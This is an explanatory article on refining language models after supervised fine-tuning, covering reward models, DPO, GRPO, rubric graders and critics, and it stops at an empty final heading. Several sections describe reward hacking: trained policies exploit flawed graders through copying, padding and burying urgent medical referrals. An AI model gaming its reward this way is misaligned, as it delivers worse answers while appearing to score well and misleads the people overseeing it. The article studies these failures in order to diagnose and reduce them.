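# Refining language models after supervised fine-tuning: reward models, value models and adversarial imitation

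## Supervised fine-tuning and the stage that follows it

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing a passage but poor at answering questions. For example, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany (Nathan Lambert, RLHF Book, print edition 2026). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the model to imitate example responses, called demonstrations. Many add a refinement stage after that, in which a learned scorer rates the model's own responses. Developers use these ratings either to train the model further or to select among candidate responses during generation.

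The refinement stage matters most when the training data contains bad responses as well as good ones, because the SFT loss can directly use only the good ones.

### A language model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, a rule that gives a probability to each available action is a policy. A language model fits that description with tokens as the actions. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

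$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on for the tokens in order. SFT adjusts θ so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. For a demonstration *y\**, the loss in its usual form, as in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), is the negative of $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the demonstration's token number *t*, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The loss is then a sum with one term per token:

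$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T)$$

Developers normally mask out the prompt, so the sum covers only the response and the model learns to answer users rather than predict their questions.

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour left me her spare key. Can I hold a party in her flat while she is away?" The demonstration is "Ask her first", with each word treated as one token. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole response has probability 0.1, and the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, which raises the response's probability to 0.27 and lowers the loss to 1.31. More than half of this improvement comes from the middle token, to which the model had given the lowest probability.

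### What the loss leaves out

Each step of SFT raises the probability of the demonstration's tokens. Since probabilities sum to one, the probabilities of other tokens must fall, but the loss does not depend on which ones. If the probability of "her" rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the other tokens lose a total of 0.25, and the loss is the same whether that comes from a harmless synonym or the first word of an insult. SFT also raises the probability of any bad responses left in the dataset.

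Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The log probability of the rejected responses rose as well, and some of them ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts. Both responses to a prompt are conversational replies on the same subject, so learning the register of one also makes the other more probable. The concern has persisted with larger models, and *RLSR* (2025) still lists biased and unsafe text among the behaviours that can remain after SFT.

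The loss also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate careless demonstrations as well as careful ones. Quality can even improve while the likelihood of held-out demonstrations falls. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, yet people preferred the output of models trained for more passes.

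*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient in RL terms, as if the model had sampled a response and received a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. A good paraphrase therefore gets the same reward as a bad response. The rewritten gradient also contains a weight of one over the response's probability, which makes the updates very large for demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability. Multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token cancels this weight. On five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary SFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, while the corrected loss raised it to 31.6%. The result may not carry over from mathematics to questions of value, but it suggests that some of the gap between SFT baselines and the methods that follow SFT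 may come from a fixable defect in SFT.

SFT also doesn't train the model to continue from its own output, and changing the weights in the loss does not fix this. During SFT the model always predicts the next token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from what it has just written. If it opens with "Sure" where the demonstration had "Ask", it may have to continue from text that its training never covered.

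### Sampling, scoring and updating

When the refinement stage takes the form of further training, it starts from the model's own text. The model samples a response, a scorer rates it, and an update raises or lowers its probability. The basic rule for the update is the policy gradient, where *r* is the score and *J* the average score that training tries to increase:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

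The term $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ also appears in the SFT loss, but here *y* is a sample and the term is multiplied by a score. In practice, developers first subtract the expected score. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected. If "Ask her first" scores 0.9, "She won't find out" scores 0.3 and the expected score is 0.6, the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. The update makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, which provides the negative signal that SFT lacks.

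Without a constraint, this procedure pushes the policy towards responses that the scorer overrates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a model trained only to maximise a sentiment classifier's score would produce incoherent text. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty lowers the score of any response that is more probable under the policy than under a reference model, usually the SFT model. A coefficient β scales the penalty. At β = 0.05, a response that is eight times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.1 from its score. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the text close to the kind that the scorer could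 rate reliably.

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from a human writer, another model or an older copy of the same model. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a halfway case, developers sample responses from the SFT model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes it as offline because the sampling happens only once.

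Going from SFT to RL usually makes the data on-policy and also makes bad responses count against the model. *RL's Razor* (2025) separated these two changes by comparing four training methods, one for each combination, on science questions. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the original model and forgetting less of what it could do before. Whether the method used negative examples made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributed the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty or the way of estimating advantages. It also found that SFT on responses regenerated at every pass through the data, a more efficient substitute, reduced forgetting substantially. Both experiments measured forgetting, though, and a method can preserve old abilities without doing much about unwanted responses.

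On-policy training is also limited, because it can only reward responses the model samples. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built an artificial arithmetic task in which each problem could be solved by working forwards or backwards, and controlled which methods the SFT data contained. After RL on harder problems, models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both passed 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. No new method appeared during RL, so at least in this setting, the models could only choose among methods they had already learned from SFT.

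The score can come from a fixed check, such as a unit test on generated code, and is then called a verifiable reward. Questions of value rarely allow such a check, so developers train a scorer. A reward model scores a finished response. A value model, or critic, predicts from an unfinished response the score that the finished one will get. A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's own outputs, and the policy earns a high score when the discriminator classifies its output as a demonstration. The discriminator is relevant to Wu and colleagues' claim that SFT is the only viable option when a dataset contains only good examples. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already mentioned a way around this, which is to sample from the model and contrast the samples with the good examples.

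### Aligned and unaligned responses

In the earlier example of the neighbour's key, a dataset about everyday morals would probably label "Ask her first, and drop the idea if she says no" aligned and "Go ahead, just clean up before she gets back" unaligned. Both labels are relative to the dataset, since they record what certain people decided under certain instructions, and other instructions can reverse them. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a compliant answer to a dangerous request could rank higher in training and lower in the evaluation. Even under a single set of instructions, their training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

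An unaligned response becomes a negative example when it is used in training to show the model what to avoid. Other negative examples are just incorrect or irrelevant.

In the simplest form of mixed data, each record holds a prompt, one response and a label. A developer who wants only SFT can easily filter out the records labeled unaligned.

Preference data instead pairs two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. It became common partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) observes. A single prompt can also yield many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. But a preference is only relative, so if both responses are bad, SFT on the preferred one will still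 teach the model a bad answer.

A third form treats the unaligned response as a draft and the aligned one as its correction. *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022) models the chain of edits that turns one into the other. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) gets a similar effect from ordinary preference pairs by training the model to write the preferred response when given the prompt and the rejected response. Because the rejected response is part of the input, the loss does not raise its probability.

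A model seems to learn more from bad examples when answers are ranked than when they are only labelled good or bad. Askell and colleagues compared imitation with preference modelling, which trains a model to score the better of two responses higher, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Preference modelling did much better on tasks where answers can be ranked, such as judging the quality of summaries. It did about as well as imitation where there were only two labels, such as morally acceptable or unacceptable. This is discouraging for datasets that only label answers as aligned or unaligned, but the experiment measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write after training on a score. Two-valued scores have since proved sufficient for RL in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

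### How the sequence became standard

Learning a reward from human comparisons became established in video games, where a 2017 project led by Paul Christiano had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that people preferred to the original 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

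Stiennon and colleagues then worked more closely with their labelers and compared the results directly with SFT. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times its size. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and length explained roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter models' advantage over SFT.

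In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, the three-step recipe that others copied. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs for 33,000, and ran RL with a KL penalty on 31,000 more. Labelers preferred the result to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. The comparison reflects extra human data as well as the change of method, because the SFT model was not trained on the rankings.

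ChatGPT followed the same plan, and later recipes have extended it. According to the RLHF Book, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs before a short run of RL on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 (2025) was trained with large-scale RL on reasoning problems near the start, then with SFT again on about 800,000 examples, most of them filtered from the RL model's own output, and finally with another round of RL that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. By 2026 the leading models were going through many such rounds.

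## Reward models and training against them

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model, often the SFT model itself. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which replaces the network's last step, where it produces a probability for every possible next token, with a small layer that outputs one value. The network processes the whole response before it produces the score, so a bad last sentence can lower the score of an otherwise good answer. The meaning of the score depends on the training data.

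### Labels, pairs and rubrics

When every response carries its own label, the reward model can be a binary classifier. The logistic function σ(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)) turns a score *r* into the probability that a response is aligned. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for aligned responses and towards 0 for unaligned ones. The loss is −log σ(*r*) for an aligned response and −log(1 − σ(*r*)) for an unaligned one. In the example of the neighbour's key, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the response is "Ask her first" and 2.13 if it is "Go ahead, just clean up before she gets back". The classifier's scores have a natural zero, at which both labels are equally likely. Training requires examples of both labels but no pairs of responses, and the labels don't indicate which of two aligned responses is better.

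For preference pairs, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for a pair is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response is ahead by 1 and 1.31 when it is behind by 1. This is the classifier's loss applied to a difference in scores, so Swamy and colleagues treat the fitting as ordinary logistic regression.

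The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them, and a positive score doesn't mean that a response is acceptable. The formula also assumes that each response has a single underlying score. Swamy and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable when the comparisons come from many raters, although they use it for most of their analysis.

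A rubric replaces labeled responses with a weighted list of written criteria, and a language model grades each response against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the weights of the desirable criteria a response meets and the undesirable criteria it avoids, then divide by the total weight. A rubric for the neighbour's key might give 5 points for telling the user to ask her, 2 for explaining what a spare key is for, 1 for suggesting another venue, and −4 for helping to hide the party. "Ask her first" then earns (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. "I can't help with that" earns 4/12 = 0.33 only because it avoids the last item.

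This approach needs a rubric for every prompt and a grader that can apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit for things that the answer did not contain.

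### The policy that training aims for

With a fixed reward model and a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single prompt, training maximises the expected score minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since *r*(*y*) equals β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

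The quantities in the denominator are positive but do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

The objective then becomes β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

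Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65, for a reward minus penalty of 0.41. Moving all the probability to the better response would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for a net of 0.20, about the same as leaving the reference model unchanged. The optimal probability of the better response would be more than 99.9% with β at 0.1, and only 29% with β at 2.

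A response that the reference model never produces has a weight of zero, whatever its reward. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in the division by *Z*, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry model has no effect here.

### One training step

Nobody can compute *Z* for real text, because it sums over every possible response. So training approaches the optimum through many small updates, each with four parts.

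1. The current policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the training program stores the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. Many implementations subtract the KL penalty from the score at this point.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, to get the advantage.
4. The program updates the policy with these advantages.

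The usual update rule, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how much one batch can change the model. It divides a token's new probability by its probability at sampling time and gives no extra reward for pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. PPO normally gets its baseline from a critic, another model that must be trained and kept in memory.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. For response *i*, the advantage is

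$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of responses in the group and std is their standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. With rewards of 0 or 1, the case that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works through, a rare success gets a large push: one correct response among eight has an advantage of +2.65, and the seven others −0.38 each. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

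Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between learned scores. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, slightly larger at the extremes than those of the well-separated group above. If the small differences are noise in the reward model, that noise affects the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

Length causes a second distortion. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a form of the objective in which each response contributes an average over its tokens, so a long bad response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *OR Else* (2026) discusses Dr. GRPO, a later variant that corrects a bias towards longer responses.

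Training against a reward model involves a lot of text. A typical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every step for 300 steps, or about 154,000 responses in total.

### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) turns the formula for the optimum around. Solving it for the reward gives

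$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same *Z*, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. Developers can therefore put the policy's own log probabilities where the reward model's scores would go and train the policy directly on pairs. For a given prompt, the score that stands in for the reward is $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

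$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The earlier numbers illustrate the equivalence. Suppose labelers prefer the second response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is 50%. Training raises the probability of the second response from 0.2 and lowers that of the first from 0.8. When they reach 0.65 and 0.35, the implied gap is 0.5 × (log 3.25 − log 0.44), or about 1. The prediction now matches the labelers' preference, so training stops at the same policy that maximising the reward minus the penalty would produce.

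DPO trains on preference pairs using a reference model, without sampling from the policy. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. It can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. The pairs are also fixed before training, so they may stop resembling what the policy writes as it changes. In online DPO, the policy writes two new responses to each prompt during training, and a judge picks the better one.

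### Over-optimisation

If training continues for too long, the reward model's score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the part of the labelers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that under RL the gold score followed

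$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score began to fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one.

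An imperfect score doesn't necessarily produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which the learned score equals the true score plus a constant and so ranks every response correctly. Gao and colleagues also worked out that ordinary independent noise would slow the true improvement without reversing it. They attributed the reversal to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length improves them.

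Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted DPO and related methods, and that model quality often started to decline before training had covered the dataset once.

#### How much data supports how much training

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the size of the preference dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which each response's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* from the reference policy, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with log *M*, increasing by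 about 0.7 units each time the dataset doubles.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing return is more certain than its exact shape. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%. The pattern held even when noise flipped a third of the labels. But they selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, and nobody has yet checked the rule on a policy that changes during training.

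#### Graders under pressure

Models also over-optimise against rubric graders, and here the cause is easier to locate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and examined the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit since the previous checkpoint. A panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. In the science run, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders made much the same kinds of mistakes, most commonly giving credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

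The problem persisted with a stronger grader. In the medical run that used one, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are the cause, because they gave 90% of the weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors and failures of restraint, though they note that this evidence is only correlational.

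*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a different possible cause, adding up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage, a rubric score of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, a score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training. Asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

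| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

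Shortening answers and changing the weights made almost no difference. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. In the last row, each group also has a sentence naming something that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Adding up credit for separate criteria therefore explains part of the decline in medicine, but even the best version remains 17 points below the untrained model. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, and in writing there was no decline.

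#### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a misleading guide for choosing a reward model. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, some by reasoning first and others by answering immediately, and used these judges for online DPO. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the resulting policies in Elo points, the scale used for chess players.

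At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than the judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Those policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's score rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. At the same point, a policy trained with the same judge without any judge training scored 542. A reasoning judge stopped early, at 79% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version at 82%.

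The ranking of the two formats is less certain than the warning about accuracy. The gold judge itself answers at once, and all the models come from one family. When Raychev and colleagues had another judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the answer-at-once run 42 times, which is close to chance.

#### What has helped

Larger judges helped in the same experiments, even when they were larger than the policy. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-at-once judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1,488 to 1,719 points.

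The evidence for the KL penalty as a remedy is poor. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a β of 0.04 restored appropriateness only by nearly halting learning. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings from the weakest penalty they tried. The penalty can still help, as stopping early can, but it doesn't correct a flawed score.

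Deciding when to stop training requires a signal other than the learned score, which was still rising after quality had peaked in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the program then measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh responses also slows over-optimisation, though the gains shrink with each round.

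Another option is to skip RL on the score and use SFT instead. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, SFT on example responses from the same rubric dataset reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the untrained model and far above every RL run. The comparison was uneven, because SFT used finished answers while the RL runs used only prompts and scores. Across seven benchmarks in four fields, however, SFT averaged 45.0, below RL on the weighted sum (45.6) and RL on the rewritten groups (46.9).

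## Value models: scoring an unfinished response

A reward model gives a finished response a single score, which doesn't show which parts helped or hurt. If one bad sentence spoils a long answer, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the answer. A value model, or critic, instead predicts the final score from each point in the response, so training can reward or penalize individual tokens. Critics were standard while PPO dominated, but many developers abandoned them after GRPO appeared. Since 2025, several groups have worked out why critics failed and how to fix them.

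### The value of a prefix

A prefix is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. Write $s_t$ for the prefix just before token number *t*. Its value is the average final reward over all the ways in which the policy might complete the response from there:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid s_t \,\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for an aligned response and 0 for an unaligned one, the value of an unfinished response is the probability that the finished one will be aligned. A direct way to estimate it is to let the policy finish the same prefix a hundred times and average the scores, but doing this at every token would take far too much compute, so a critic predicts the value instead. The critic is built like a reward model, usually at about the policy's size, but outputs a number at every position.

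The critic learns from the responses the policy samples anyway. In the simplest version, the target at every position is the reward the response received at the end, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. If three of four responses with similar openings end with a reward of 1 and the fourth with 0, a prediction of 0.75 for those openings gives the lowest loss.

A critic often starts as a copy of a reward model, which gives a finished response the same score whichever policy wrote it. But the critic predicts the value of a prefix, which depends on the policy that will complete it. For example, the prefix "Go ahead" might have a value of 0.1 under the SFT model and 0.6 under a later policy that usually adds "once she has agreed". Developers therefore keep training the critic as the policy changes.

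"Value" here means expected reward, not moral worth. For example, a critic trained on a reward for flattery would assign high values to flattering openings. The classifier that *Second Thoughts are Best* calls "value modeling" is not a critic in this sense.

### From values to advantages

The change in value from one token to the next measures what that token did to the response's prospects. This change is called the temporal-difference residual:

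$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward given right after token *t*. It is zero for every token except the last, which receives the final score. When developers apply the KL penalty at each token, $r_t$ also includes that penalty. The value after the last token is zero.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds each token's residual to the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

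$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the policy answers the question about the neighbour's flat with "No problem if she agrees", split for simplicity into three tokens. The critic predicts 0.5 before the response starts. It predicts 0.8 after "No", which looks like the start of a refusal, and 0.3 after "No problem", which looks like permission. The complete response receives a final reward of 1 because it ends with the condition "if she agrees".

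| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.23 | +0.5 |
| "problem" | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.15 | +0.2 |
| "if she agrees" | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

At λ = 0, each token's advantage is just its own residual. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the value before the token. For "No", this is (0.3 − 0.5) + 0.7 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

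The choice of λ trades variance against bias. A high λ increases variance because each token's advantage depends more on the tokens that happen to be sampled after it. Suppose the policy had instead finished with "at all", for a reward of 0. At λ = 1, the advantage of "No" would change from +0.5 to −0.5, although the token and everything before it were the same. At λ = 0, it would stay at +0.3.

The bias comes from errors in the critic. Suppose the policy adds the condition nine times out of ten after "No problem", so the true value there is 0.9, not the critic's estimate of 0.3. Then "problem" raised the value from 0.8 to 0.9. At λ = 0 its estimated advantage is still −0.5, however many responses are sampled. At λ = 1 the estimate is +0.2 nine times out of ten and −0.8 otherwise, which averages to the correct +0.1. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and the policy gradient subtracts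 the same baseline whichever token comes next, so errors in it add noise but cancel on average.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

GRPO cannot distinguish between tokens in this way. If the group average is 0.5, every token of "No problem if she agrees" gets +0.5 before division by the standard deviation, including the token that nearly turned the answer into permission.

Many developers accepted this loss of detail. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source projects largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, citing lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of value estimates. *PS-PPO* (2026) gives similar reasons for dropping the critic when the rewards come from a reward model.

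It is somewhat surprising that training on one number per response works so well. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that backpropagation through a transformer's attention layers carries some information about how earlier positions affect later rewards. Their exact result treats the choice of tokens as continuous, so it is only approximate for real text, whose tokens are discrete.

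*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an update has to wait until every response in a group is finished. This delay matters most for agents, whose attempts at a task can vary greatly in length. Its method, SAO, brings back the critic so that training needs only one response per prompt. But *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports long, asynchronous runs with one response per prompt and no critic, so avoiding groups is no longer a decisive reason to train a critic.

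### Repairing the critic

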